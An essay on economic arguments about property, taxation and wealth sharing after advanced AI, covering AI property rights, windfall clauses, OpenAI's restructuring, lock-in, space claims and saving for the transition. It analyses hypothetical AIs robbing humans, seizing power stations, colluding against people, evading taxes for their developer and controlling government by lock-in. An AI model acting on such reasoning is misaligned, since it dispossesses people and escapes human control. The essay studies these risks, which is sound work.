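The economist Robin Hanson has argued since 2009 that AIs could have good reason to uphold human property, whatever they think of people. He compares living among very capable machines to retiring abroad. A retiree has little work to offer the locals and hardly needs to share their tastes, as long as they obey laws that protect his savings. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson argues that trade, contracts and treaties already keep the peace among people who want very different things. He advises putting people and machines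 under the same institutions and mixing them, so that many alliances include both.

AI systems cannot currently take part in those institutions. The law treats them as the property of the companies that build them, so they can't own anything or sue anyone, and their owners may delete them at will. Several writers propose giving AIs property rights to make people safer.

### Why a thief might hold back

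*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) models people and AIs as two players who can each attack the other or leave it alone. A successful surprise attack is worth 5,000 to the attacker and leaves the victim with nothing. Each player gets 1,000 if both attack and 3,000 if neither does. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack, although both would prefer peace.

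A treaty against attacking would not help, because no court would be left after an attack to punish whoever broke it. But a court could enforce small contracts, such as one in which an AI might sell a vaccine formula for some computing time. If every deal has a payoff of 3 for each side, 1,667 deals are worth more than a successful attack, which would end the trading.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the fact that later gains count for less, and suggest that it would only raise the number of deals needed. This is too optimistic, because if each deal is worth 0.1 percent less today than the one before it, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, and attacking is the better choice. Peace in their model also requires each side to expect peace from the other, since a player who foresees an attack does better by attacking too.

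People must have something to sell as well. Salib and Goldstein think they might, even if AIs were better at every task. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she saves money by paying an accountant $300. AIs that were short of chips might pay people to maintain the data centres, because human workers don't need chips. But people do need energy, and Salib and Goldstein accept that if energy were the scarce resource, AIs would do better to seize the power stations and let people starve. They also accept that their scheme fails if human labour loses all its value.

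Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* tries to show why AIs would respect human property even if they didn't need human labour. Non-federal property in Alaska is worth roughly $1 trillion, and the other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights and divide the proceeds. Assadi thinks they don't mainly because every other owner would fear being next, and people who expect to be robbed stop working and investing. By the same reasoning, AIs that robbed idle humans would make each other fear for their own property.

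His argument compares a single gain with a lasting loss. A group of AIs strong enough to rob everyone does better to leave human property alone if:

G < C + p × δB / (1 − δ)

G is what the AIs could take, and C is what they would lose by taking it, including from any damage people do in resisting. B is what secure property is worth to the AIs each year, compared with living in fear of each other. δ is the yearly discount factor, and p is the chance that robbing humans would destroy that security.

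Suppose human property is worth 500 to the AIs, taking it costs 50, B is 40 a year and δ is 0.95. Secure property from next year onwards is then worth 760 to them. If robbing humans were certain to end that security, the AIs would lose 810 and gain 500, so they would not steal. If the chance were only 30 percent, the expected cost would be 278, and they would steal. The table shows how high the chance must be to deter them.

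| Value of human property | Patient AIs (δ = 0.95) | Impatient AIs (δ = 0.80) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 59% | Even certainty is not enough |
| 100 | 7% | 31% |

An AI whose owner may delete it next year has strong reason to put immediate gains ahead of future ones, which is an argument for giving AIs secure rights. Assadi expects AIs to end up with most property because they will earn more than people and invest their earnings. This could make human property safer, since the smaller the human share becomes, the less there is to gain by stealing it.

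### Could AIs rob only humans?

The chance p is the weak point. In the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, the host Daniel Filan suggested that AIs could distinguish between those who produce something and those who don't. They could then rob humans, who produce nothing, without giving any working AI cause to worry.

Assadi replied that newer models will eventually make working AIs obsolete, leaving them to live on savings like humans. A rule that lets the useful rob those who are no longer useful would therefore threaten those AIs too. Filan asked about AIs so good that nothing could replace them. Assadi thought they would still need weaker AIs, which might go on strike or demand higher wages if they saw humans robbed. But the strongest AIs could destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers, an option that human conquerors never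 had. Assadi answered that the victims could wreck the computers first and that small, cheap models may always be best for simple jobs.

His argument fails if one AI can do everything alone, because there would be no other AIs to frighten. Assadi put the chance of runaway improvement in AI software at 5 to 10 percent, and he expected AIs to join the human economy gradually because their abilities were uneven. When he wrote, around the start of 2026, models that could solve olympiad problems still struggled to book a flight. As such gaps close, AIs have less time to come to depend on human institutions.

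AIs that could make perfectly reliable promises to each other would also be dangerous, since they could agree to rob humans but not each other. Assadi doubts that AIs could make such promises. He argues that an AI would prove little by showing another its code, because neural networks are opaque even to the AIs that run on them, and that an enforcer they built together might contain a back door. He adds that a gap in sophistication does not by itself lead to robbery, and gives the example of Amazon, which does not rob a man selling ice cream on the beach. But if Amazon did rob him, it would have to answer to courts and police that it does not run.

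Working property systems have excluded many groups. Under English common law, a married woman's money and goods generally became her husband's, until Parliament changed this in 1870 and 1882. Other owners' property was still among the most secure in the world, and men did not fear for theirs because they did not expect to be in a wife's position. An AI likewise cannot become human, but it can become obsolete. Assadi's reply therefore works only if AIs would see humans as being robbed because they are obsolete, rather than because they are human.

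The Cherokee are a harder case for Assadi because they had adopted modern farming and a government modelled on America's. In the 1830s, Georgia gave their land to white settlers by lottery, and the federal government drove them west. Assadi calls this irrational, since other tribes stopped trusting American promises and fought costly wars. That may be right, but the fear did not spread to white landowners, whose titles remained valid. Salib and Goldstein cite research on the Portuguese Inquisition, which targeted rich merchants of Jewish descent and took their assets. In that case the harm did spread, as foreign merchants grew wary of lending to anyone in Portugal because they could not recover a loan once the Inquisition had jailed the debtor. The Inquisition still lasted for almost three centuries.

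Filan also pointed out that people kill pigs without worrying about the example they set for future AIs. Assadi replied that pigs don't respect such a rule themselves, and that most people have never considered that something stronger might come along. People who work on AI risk have considered it, and Filan noted that most of them still aren't vegetarians. Assadi said the argument might be a reason for him to become a vegetarian again.

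He is more convincing when he doubts that conquerors usually take everything. The Aztec royal family became Spanish nobility, and some Indian princes kept their lands throughout British rule. He considers Tasmania the clearest case where taking everything may have benefited the conquerors. British settlers there met a people with very little technology and no authorities to negotiate with, and no legal system covered both sides.

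Partial losses are much more common, and peaceful bargaining can produce them. Salib and Goldstein imagine a war that destroys 20 percent of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40 percent from fighting, so both prefer a peaceful split that gives each at least that much. If AIs instead had a 95 percent chance of winning, they could expect 76 percent and people 4 percent. Both would then prefer peace to war as long as people kept between 4 and 24 percent. If people owned half of everything, the AIs would have a reason to threaten war until people gave up more than half of what they had.

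### Losing property under the law

AIs could also take human property without breaking any rules. Suppose a family's plot would rent for $5,000 a year, and AI companies that want it for a data centre offer $500,000. Under today's property taxes, the family could sell and be rich. But if the state taxed away nearly all of the plot's rental value, the plot would sell for almost nothing, and the family could not afford to stay. Economists like this kind of land tax because it discourages so little. It would do the family no harm if the state shared the revenue equally among a small enough population, so the outcome depends on who controls the budget. Tenants would be priced out even without the tax, because the companies would outbid them.

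One precedent is the tax that British colonial governments in Africa charged on each hut. They demanded cash, which pushed many farmers into working for wages. After full automation, people would have no wages to pay such a tax with.

By Assadi's argument, humans would have some protection here too, since a tax that ruined idle humans could also ruin retired AIs. But a law can single out humans without mentioning them. AIs don't eat or breathe, so they would not mind a heavy tax on farmland and might see no reason to keep rules against air pollution. Salib and Goldstein observe that governments rarely tax foreign companies into ruin, even though these companies cannot vote, because the country would lose their trade. Humans with nothing to sell would not have that protection.

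### AIs that obey and AIs that judge

The scenarios so far involve AIs that want things for themselves. But developers are trying to build AIs that follow instructions, and a perfectly obedient AI would have no interest in owning anything. What happens to property would then depend on whom the AI obeys.

If AIs put the law first, existing property titles would be as secure as courts and legislatures made them, and a tax on capital would be easier to collect. An AI adviser would refuse to hide a client's income, although it would look for every legal way to reduce the tax. Alexander expects something close to this. He thinks companies will keep telling their AIs to serve users well, respect national law and defer to some kind of board, which may later include the government. In his view, money could keep its value because the new economy would grow out of the old one and nobody would have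 time to replace it.

If AIs put their developer first, everyone's property would depend on the developer's respect for the law. A developer facing a levy of half its stock could order its AIs to move its assets abroad or to stop working for the tax office.

An AI that acted on its own moral judgement would be the greatest threat to large fortunes and perhaps the best hope for people without wealth. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a reply to Hanson, argues that an AI that wanted what was good for you would be far better for you than one that only traded with you.

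How much such an AI would redistribute depends on its moral views. Suppose it thinks that doubling anyone's income does the same amount of good. Taking $1 million from someone with an income of $1 billion would then do about one seven-hundredth as much harm as doubling one person's income does good. The same money would double the incomes of fifty people who live on $20,000. The AI would keep redistributing until incomes were nearly equal, because in an automated economy it would not need to worry about discouraging work. An AI that believed people were entitled to whatever they had acquired honestly would leave most fortunes alone, but it might give back land that the owners' ancestors had stolen.

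AI systems might also decide that others besides humans deserve a share of income. If they divided income equally among eight billion people and a trillion AIs, people would together receive about 0.8 percent. Even that could be plenty in a vastly larger economy.

### AIs as owners and voters

Giving AIs property rights would itself take property from people. Shareholders in AI companies now own the AIs and everything they earn. Assadi compares the change to the end of slavery, after which former slave owners kept their other assets. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in 1833, Parliament gave the owners £20 million and the enslaved people nothing. AI companies would presumably ask for compensation too, and a public fund that held their shares would share their losses.

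The loss might be small, however, because cheap AI software earns almost nothing in Growiec and colleagues' model. But such low earnings would weaken the case for AI property, because an AI that earned only enough to rent its hardware would have no savings to protect. Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs the right to copy themselves freely, for safety reasons, and this limit might also keep AI wages up.

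Filan asked why anyone would pay to build an AI that could keep its wages. Assadi answered that companies would train AIs to want to hand their wages over, which would give the companies a commercial reason to get AI values right. A law could also give the company a partial stake in each AI's earnings. Filan objected that a company able to instil that wish could probably make the AI do anything else the company wanted, which would make property rights pointless. Assadi sees property rights as a second line of defence in case the values of later generations of AIs drift. He guesses that the risk of human extinction or enslavement is roughly 5 to 10 percent if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't.

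If AIs owned most wealth but could not vote, they would be the main taxpayers. Patel compares them to American workers on six-figure salaries, who pay about a fifth of their income to old people they have never met. The workers pay because refusing would be more trouble, though they might leave if the rate were 99 percent. Assadi's point about obsolescence also applies, because an AI that expected to be out of work in ten years would have a selfish reason to support a basic income, unlike most human robot owners.

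But an AI would want to receive the basic income as well. Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on whether AIs should vote, but note that on one view votes mostly decide who gets public money. Suppose a country has 100 million human voters and gives the vote to a billion AIs. A leader could win a majority without any human votes, and if the state divided its revenue equally among all voters, humans would get about 9 percent of it. If the AIs obeyed the company that made them, that company would control the election.

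AIs that think independently would not necessarily vote as a bloc, since obsolete models might want to tax successful ones. But they might easily agree about humans, because anyone who lived on an index fund might look to them like one of Alexander's "immortal unemployed plutocrats".

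## Can promises and claims made before the transition bind what follows?

People who expect to lose their bargaining power to AIs, or to the owners of AIs, have a reason to settle the division of wealth now, while companies still need workers, customers and permission to build data centres. Some companies and founders have already promised to share future fortunes. Other proposals would train AI systems to uphold an agreement, or distribute claims on stars before anyone reaches them. All of these would need somebody to enforce the terms once breaking them had become far more profitable than it is today.

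### Promises by companies

*The Windfall Clause* (Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, 2020) proposed that AI companies sign a binding promise to give away part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough could explain them. The clause measures profits against world output, so a company with ordinary profits gives nothing. Suppose a company must give away half of all profits above 1 percent of world output, and world output is $100 trillion. A company that earned $500 billion would owe nothing, while one that earned $5 trillion would owe $2 trillion.

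The promise is cheap when the company makes it. If the company sees a 1 percent chance of owing $2 trillion in 20 years and discounts the future at 10 percent a year, the expected cost today is about $3 billion. Once the breakthrough has happened, the cost is the full $2 trillion, and it may come due every year. The company could then move its AI to an affiliate that never signed, or reinvest so much that it reported little profit.

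If an AI company signs a windfall clause, promising to give away part of any extreme profits, a charity named in the contract could sue for the money while courts function. But voters could tax the same profits without any clause, so the promise adds most for people who have no vote in the company's home country. A clause signed by an American company could pay Kenyans, for example, who cannot vote for Congress. If the political order broke down, a charity that won in court could collect only what the new rulers allowed.

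OpenAI once had something close to a windfall clause. When it created a profit-making arm in 2019, it limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment, and anything above the limit belonged to the nonprofit that controlled the company. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten in January 2025 that this was about as socially responsible as an AI company could be. OpenAI had just announced a plan to change the arrangement, and he quoted an investor who looked forward to unlimited gains.

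OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025. According to its announcement, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of a new public benefit corporation. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47. All own ordinary shares, with no cap on returns. The Foundation also has the right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, but the announcement did not say how many. OpenAI has since sold new shares, which dilute these stakes.

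A simplified example shows what the public gained and lost. Suppose investors had put in $10 billion under the old terms, with returns on all of it capped at 100 times the investment, so they could receive at most $1 trillion. The last column leaves out dilution and the Foundation's right to extra shares.

| Final value of the company | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Foundation's part at 26% |
|---|---|---|
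| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |
| $100 trillion | $99 trillion | $26 trillion |

The new terms are better for the nonprofit if OpenAI becomes merely a very large company, but much worse if it ends up producing a large share of the world's income, which is the case the cap was meant for.

The Foundation still appoints OpenAI's directors and can dismiss them. Delaware's attorney general required the directors to consider only the company's mission, and not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security questions. That condition does not cover how the company divides its money. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had the power to challenge the restructuring because they supervise charities, and they used it to negotiate. Members of the public who might one day have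 received the money had no part in the talks. So the cap disappeared within seven years, in a working legal system, before OpenAI had made any of the profits the cap was meant to limit.

The public has even less power over a public benefit corporation that no charity controls. Anthropic is one, and its directors must balance a public purpose against shareholders' returns. Under Delaware law, only shareholders who own at least 2 percent of the shares, or $2 million worth if the company is listed, can sue to enforce that balance.

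### Promises by founders

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that all of the company's co-founders had pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Amodei has also signed the Giving What We Can Pledge, a public promise to give a tenth. Scott Alexander joked in Astral Codex Ten that the worst anyone has to fear, therefore, is owning a moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

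A public pledge that names no recipient gives nobody a right to sue. The founders could bind themselves by irrevocably transferring shares to a charity now. But they would still choose the charity, and the pledge covers only their own holdings. If they owned 15 percent of the company together, the pledge would commit 12 percent of it. A founder worth $1 trillion would have $200 billion left after keeping the promise in full.

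If the political order survives, the pledges could add a large amount of charity to whatever voters decide to raise in taxes. If it does not, a founder who had lost his shares would have nothing to give, and one who had joined the new rulers would give only if he still wanted to.

### Rules inside AI systems

Contracts depend on courts for enforcement, but a rule trained into an AI could work without a court because the AI would refuse orders that broke it. In the same January 2025 essay, Alexander wondered whether anyone was asking the government to check the documents that set out how AI models should behave. If a model is supposed to side with its developer when instructions conflict, the White House could ask the developer to put the government first. Alexander thought companies would easily agree to this now, and that it might matter enormously later.

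An AI model that put obeying the government above obeying the law would help a president who ignored an election result. To put the law first, a model would have to judge which orders were lawful. Under the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, the models must refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. But Anthropic can rewrite that rule, and publishing it does not prove that the models follow it.

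While the political order lasts, a legislature could require that AI models be trained to refuse to help overthrow it, and could send inspectors to check the training. It would be too late to add this rule after the order collapsed. If the rule was already in place and nobody could secretly retrain the models, plotters might be unable to use even their own AI systems. The rule might therefore help prevent a collapse, whereas a contract is useful only if the order survives.

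*AI 2040*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, would go much further. The group, which also wrote *AI 2027*, presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China slow AI development so that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, arrives only in 2040. Alexander, who wrote small parts of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that AIs would take over the "sovereignty layer" of government once researchers were very certain they could trust them. Presidents would still make policy, but an AI would control the nuclear missiles and refuse to fire them for someone attempting a coup.

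If this worked, a break in the political order would become very difficult, and property and taxes would depend on ordinary politics. But if the researchers had misjudged the AIs, nobody could take the missiles back.

### Agreements nobody can change

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that AI could keep an institution's goals the same for millions of years or longer. Human institutions drift because people change their minds, or die and are replaced by people who want other things. An AI can store its goals as data and compare copies. Suppose three copies each have a 1 percent chance of being corrupted in any year, and the two that agree always repair the one that differs. The goals are at risk only if at least two copies are corrupted in the same year, a chance of about 0.03 percent. With five copies, at least three would have to be corrupted,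 a chance of about 0.001 percent. The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, so it doesn't hold if they all share a flaw.

Finnveden and his co-authors also suggest that rival groups could strike a bargain and give AIs goals that reflect it. The AIs would then carry out the bargain even after one side had grown strong enough to break it. *Freeing Thucydides*, an essay quoted in *Plan A, by AI-2040* (2026), applies a similar idea to war. A rising state cannot bind its future self, so a declining state may prefer to fight while it still can, unless AI can enforce the rising state's promises.

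Workers who face automation are in the same position as the declining state. In the nineteenth century, the vote made the elite's promises believable. Owners could now try to make theirs believable by offering AIs that run the share registry, send 30 percent of every dividend to the public and refuse any order to stop. *Plan A, by AI-2040* expresses doubt that early systems could do this, and questions why anyone should expect the AIs of 2035 to keep their word.

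The same method would also protect an unjust division. In March 1861, the US Congress approved the Corwin Amendment, which would have forbidden any later amendment allowing Congress to abolish slavery in the states. Too few states ratified it, and in 1865 the Thirteenth Amendment ended slavery. If AIs had been enforcing the earlier bargain over slavery, the later majority could not have overturned it. An agreement made in 2030 might similarly reserve 90 percent of income for the people who owned AI shares that year and bind everyone born afterwards.

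Goldstein and Salib think the danger of such a lock-in is overstated. The argument depends on a single institution having unchallenged economic and military dominance, and they point out that none ever has. Elections, separate branches of government and individual rights all work against such dominance. They also doubt that rival groups would want to bind themselves so tightly, since contracts and laws already let people choose how firmly to commit and for how long.

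This is a good objection to a worldwide lock-in but a weaker one to a local lock-in, because AIs that ran one country's police and share registry could freeze the division of wealth there without dominating anyone else. Past rulers also depended on human soldiers and officials, who could desert them. And if Goldstein and Salib are right that a society cannot lock in an unjust division, it cannot lock in a generous one either, so people without wages would have to keep winning elections to keep their share.

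One compromise is to make agreements temporary. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* recommends that major new institutions expire unless their members renew them. Its example is Intelsat, the American-led project that built the first global communications satellite network. Intelsat began under interim agreements, and its members started negotiating permanent ones five years later. Other countries joined partly because they knew the first terms would not last.

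Those countries could hope to bargain from a stronger position the second time, but workers would expect to be in a weaker one. If their bargaining power is about to disappear, a deal that comes up for renewal in ten years protects them for ten years at most. They would do better with a permanent minimum payment and the rest open to revision.

### Who gets the stars?

Space contains far more resources than Earth, and nobody owns them yet. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to appropriate any part of space. O'Brien, in *Is outer space a de jure common-pool resource?*, takes this to rule out an exclusive right to use any location or resource there. The United States reads the treaty more loosely. As *Developing a Global Order for Space Resources* (2021) recounts, a 2015 American law recognised property rights in space resources to reassure investors. Under that law, a company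 can own the ore it takes from an asteroid but not the asteroid itself.

The philosopher William MacAskill expects these rules to matter less than who first reaches the unowned resources in the solar system. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, he calls the likely rule "seizers keepers" and warns that a country or company could use a temporary technological lead to grab those resources and so make its lead permanent.

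Goldstein and Salib reply that a resource seldom stays with its first owner, because trade moves it to whoever can make the best use of it. An owner who hoards it encourages others to invent substitutes. They argue that clear, medium-sized, individual holdings usually work best, even if people acquire them by claiming them first. When everyone owns a resource together, nobody has much reason to improve it. If ownership is split into tiny pieces, a single holdout can block a project that needs every piece.

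Goldstein and Salib make a strong case that private owners would use space efficiently, but we can infer little from this about who would be rich, since people who start with nothing would have no stars to trade. They mention that Standard Oil no longer dominates its market, but its founder, John D. Rockefeller, kept his share of the companies that succeeded it. Their share prices soared after the break-up in 1911, and he became richer than before.

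*AI 2040* tries to avoid a race for space by distributing claims before anyone leaves Earth. In its epilogue, each person would receive about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe, or roughly two galaxies, and could sell it. The critic who objected in July 2026 to the epilogue's permanent inequality blames this freedom to sell, because the rich could use their assets on Earth to buy up the claims. A thousand galaxies hold about a thousand times as much usable energy as one. The critic argued that if energy limits how long a mind can run, people who own less would die sooner, which is much worse than having fewer luxuries.

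The critic compares the plan to Russia in the 1990s, where the state gave citizens vouchers for shares in its companies. Many people sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few owners controlled much of industry. A reader commenting on AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* doubted that this would happen with galaxies, because Earth has too little money to buy out more than a small minority. At $1 million a claim, buying out half of ten billion people would cost about ten times the value of everything people own today. People in the scenario would also face less pressure to sell than Russians did, since everyone receives a dividend that reaches $1.6 million a year by 2035. But the economic growth behind that dividend would enrich buyers too, and they could pay in instalments.

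The result depends heavily on what owners are allowed to do with their claims. Suppose three people divide 300 stars. Ada has $10 million, Ben has $100,000 and Cleo has nothing. Each receives 100 stars, and Ada offers $20,000 for any star the others will sell. Ben sells 50 and Cleo sells 90.

| Rule | Ada's stars | Ben's stars | Cleo's stars | What happens after a century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First arrival keeps everything, and Ada arrives first | 300 | 0 | 0 | Ada still owns them all unless she sells |
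| Equal claims, sales allowed | 240 | 50 | 10 | The same, unless they trade again |
| Equal claims, sales banned | 100 | 100 | 100 | The same |
| Equal claims that expire, sales allowed | 240 | 50 | 10 | Everyone gets 100 again |

With sales allowed, Cleo receives $1.8 million and may be delighted. If she got a fair price and invested the money well, she would be as rich as if she had kept the stars. But if each star turned out to be worth $2 million, she would have given up $180 million, and her descendants could not undo the sale.

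**If sales are banned**, Cleo keeps her stars but cannot sell them to buy a house or start a business. The critic accepts this drawback and notes that Americans already cannot legally sell their organs or their future Social Security benefits. A ban would also have to cover loans and very long leases, or Ada could get control of the stars without buying them.

**Claims that expire.** A claim that lasts a century would sell for nearly as much as a permanent one, because at a discount rate of 5 percent, the first hundred years of a steady income account for 99 percent of its value. Cleo could have most of the money now and 100 stars again later. As the claim neared expiry, though, Ada would have little reason to build anything that took decades to pay off.

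People might also copy themselves before the stars were divided again. If Ada made seven copies and each counted as a person, ten people would get 30 stars each. Ada and her copies would together hold 240, as many as she had bought the first time. The critic suggests counting all copies of someone as one person.

Distance is another problem for claims that expire. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away, so a hundred-year claim to it would run out long before anyone arrived. *AI 2040* considers releasing the universe in stages instead, with a tenth now, another in a century and another in a millennium. The critic would hold back more, distributing only the nearest thousand light years at first.

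Expiring claims also need the strongest enforcer. By the time they run out, Ada will have controlled four fifths of the stars for a hundred years and may be able to refuse to return them. A ban on sales would be easier to enforce because nobody would have built up so much power.

Ordinary policing could not protect any of these claims across such distances, because news that someone had invaded a galaxy might take millions of years to reach its neighbours. *AI 2040* suggests sending a superintelligent "nightwatchman" on every probe to stop colonists from seizing what belongs to others. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops the idea. The AI would stay more powerful than anyone in its star system, enforce a short universal code and otherwise leave people to govern themselves. It would accept changes to the code from legitimate authorities on Earth or elsewhere.

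Forethought acknowledges that this would be a lock-in. A code too hard to change could block moral progress, but a rogue group could rewrite the code if it were too easy to change. The nightwatchmen would also defend whatever division of property their makers had chosen, fair or not. Anyone who seized power before the first probes left would write the code and could leave out every claim that people on Earth had received. Forethought would probably oppose the scheme unless engineers could guarantee that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the narrow code.

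## Does it pay to build up wealth before the transition?

People who don't trust anyone's promises can try to secure a stake in the automated economy by saving and buying shares while they still earn wages. But these savings seem to matter only if property rights hold and little wealth is shared. If the political order breaks, new rulers may cancel the shares. If it continues and voters share the wealth, everyone will live well without savings.

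*Fortune* (2026) quoted Elon Musk in January telling people not to worry about "squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years", because he expects AI and robots to end scarcity. The essay *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* similarly advises taking the family trip to Italy now, because if AI goes well, the money will add much less to your life in 2040 than the trip would today, and if it goes badly, you may be dead. In *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement*, the columnist Allison Schrager (2026) replied that not even AI can suspend the basic laws of economics.

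Transformative AI may also fail to arrive in time. People could then keep working for a living, but that would not help an 80-year-old who no longer can. So the argument is at most a reason not to save extra because of AI, and no reason to give up ordinary retirement savings.

### Alexander's arithmetic

In a January 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander addressed well-off people in Silicon Valley who feared falling into a "permanent underclass". He wrote that oligarchs take control in only "a tiny shoreline" of outcomes between total annihilation and limitless plenty, and he thought his readers would be fine even then. If the economy grows 100-fold, anyone with $25,000 in the stock market now will have $2.5 million. A person with nothing needs 1 percent of wealth to be redistributed, or 0.0001 percent if people colonize the solar system and the economy grows a millionfold. Alexander expects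 charity and government to manage that. He still recommends saving enough to get through the transition, but doubts that turning a six-figure fortune into an eight-figure one would bring much more than pride.

The $2.5 million depends on the shares growing as fast as the economy. If new or private firms ended up with three quarters of the market, the same holding might be worth $625,000. Savings in a bank account paying 2 percent would reach only about $30,500 after ten years.

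Whether a household has saved enough also depends on prices. At a return of 3 percent, $2.5 million pays $75,000 a year. If prices stay the same, that is enough for a household that now spends $60,000 a year, including $20,000 on rent. But if the household lived somewhere land remained scarce and its rent rose tenfold, it would need $240,000 a year.

The 1 percent also has to reach the people who need it. The United States produces about $30 trillion a year, so 1 percent of an American economy 100 times larger would also be $30 trillion. Split equally, that is about $88,000 per American, but only $3,750 per person worldwide. A reader commenting on *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* expects a much smaller basic income in countries with no major AI companies to tax. In that case, savings would be worth more to people there.

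### When a small chance decides

Suppose someone can spend $10,000 on a trip worth 10 points of happiness, or invest the money until after the transition. For illustration, say they put the chance of a break at 40 percent, the chance of continuity with generous sharing at 50 percent, and the chance that property holds but little is shared at 10 percent. The table shows how many points the invested money might add in each outcome.

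| Saver | Break (40%) | Generous sharing (50%) | Little sharing (10%) | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already has $1 million | 0 | 1 | 5 | 1.0 |
| Has $50,000 | 0 | 1 | 40 | 4.5 |
| Has nothing else | 0 | 1 | 200 | 20.5 |
| Has nothing else, but charity covers the basics | 0 | 1 | 60 | 6.5 |
| The same, and small savings partly survive a break | 20 | 1 | 60 | 14.5 |

The trip is the better choice for the millionaire. Investing is better for someone with no other wealth and no charity to rely on, even though the outcome that makes it better has only a one-in-ten chance. If the other payoffs stay the same, investing beats the trip only if the money is worth more than 95 points in that outcome.

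The probability matters just as much. If the chance of little sharing were 2 percent and the chance of generous sharing 58 percent, the person with nothing else could expect only 4.6 points from investing. Alexander's advice therefore holds if little sharing really is very unlikely, or if charity would make life bearable in that case, and he believes both.

A small chance of very high returns probably does little to change this, because few people value money in proportion to its amount. Another reader of *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* imagined $1,000 growing to a trillion dollars by 2050 and buying fractions of galaxies. Even a one-in-a-million chance of that would be worth $1,000,000 on average. But if each doubling of wealth adds the same happiness, a billionfold gain adds only about 30 times as much as one doubling, and a one-in-a-million chance of it is worth almost nothing.

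The essay's author replied that this outcome needs a "Goldilocks level of power concentration". Power would have to be concentrated enough to shut billions of people out of space, but not so concentrated that the richest could dispossess someone who had skipped a holiday to buy $7,500 of Nvidia shares. This is a good answer about who gets galaxies, but it is less convincing about rent and food, because owners could easily leave small shareholders alone and still refuse to support people who had nothing.

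### What the argument leaves out

**Hardship during the transition** is the most practical reason to save. Alexander concedes in Astral Codex Ten that people in the first industries to be automated may have a very bad time before the economy has grown enough to help them. A household that spends $60,000 a year would use up $25,000 in five months, and it would not benefit if the shares it had sold later grew 100-fold.

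Even a short period of job losses from AI could bankrupt a family without savings. In the interview with Patel, Imas compared such losses to those of telephone operators, whose jobs disappeared gradually between 1920 and 1940. Many found other work at lower pay. He thought a slow decline like this could be among the worst scenarios, because it might not prompt the emergency response that a sudden rise in unemployment of 2 or 3 percentage points would. Patel added that the government would not know exactly who had lost a job to AI, and that people on ordinary wages might object to sending $200,000 a year to a former Meta employee. Trammell thought a period of slow job losses was possible but unlikely to last, since technology able to replace so many workers should also make the economy grow quickly.

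**Partial survival of property** also favours saving, as the last row of the table shows. A 90 percent tax on $2.5 million would leave $250,000, and new rulers who seized the AI companies might leave small accounts alone. Small owners could still lose out in less dramatic ways. *Keeping Capital is the Challenge* argues that buying and holding an index fund should still work, but raises the concern that people may be unable to monitor and defend what they own.

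**Relative standing** matters for things that nobody can make more of. Imas argues in *What will be scarce?* that people want such things partly for exclusivity and status. If everyone's wealth grows 100-fold, the price of a Rembrandt may grow 100-fold too, in which case someone who can't afford one now still couldn't. Alexander accepts that a neighbour's "20% bigger moon" might annoy people, but points out that they also gain status in ways unrelated to money.

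Saving to become richer than other people is partly self-defeating, because they can save more too. In Maresca's model, where richer households get more of the AI labour, everybody saves more and nobody gets ahead. The competition pushes one-year interest rates to between 10 and 16 percent, compared with about 3 percent without it.

**Political influence** is a reason to earn money, but anyone who wants money mainly to influence the future should probably spend it before the transition. The world's total wealth is very roughly $500 trillion, so $1 million saved until after the transition would be one part in 500 million of that wealth. If people spend $10 billion on AI policy and safety before then, the same $1 million would be one part in 10,000 of that spending.

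### What investors seem to expect

If investors expected transformative AI soon, they should already be saving and borrowing differently. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that this would raise real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. A simple version of the theory is:

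r = ρ + m + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience, m is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth rate of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as consumption rises. If ρ is 1 percent, γ is 1, g is 2 percent and extinction is impossible, the interest rate is 3 percent. Raising growth to 30 percent would raise the interest rate to 31 percent. If growth stayed at 2 percent but the yearly chance of extinction were 10 percent, the interest rate would be 13 percent.

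Real rates do rise with expected growth, though by less than in this example. Chow and his co-authors found that, across many countries, real rates were on average half a percentage point higher for each extra point of expected growth. But expected growth explained only a small part of the changes in real rates. In an earlier post, Chow and colleagues noted that 30- to 50-year real rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly underestimating it.

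Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that the effect of economic growth on interest rates depends on what the growth brings. If it mainly brought more of the same goods, people would have little reason to save for them. But if it brought a treatment that added 50 years of healthy life, people might save everything they could to buy it, which would push interest rates down.

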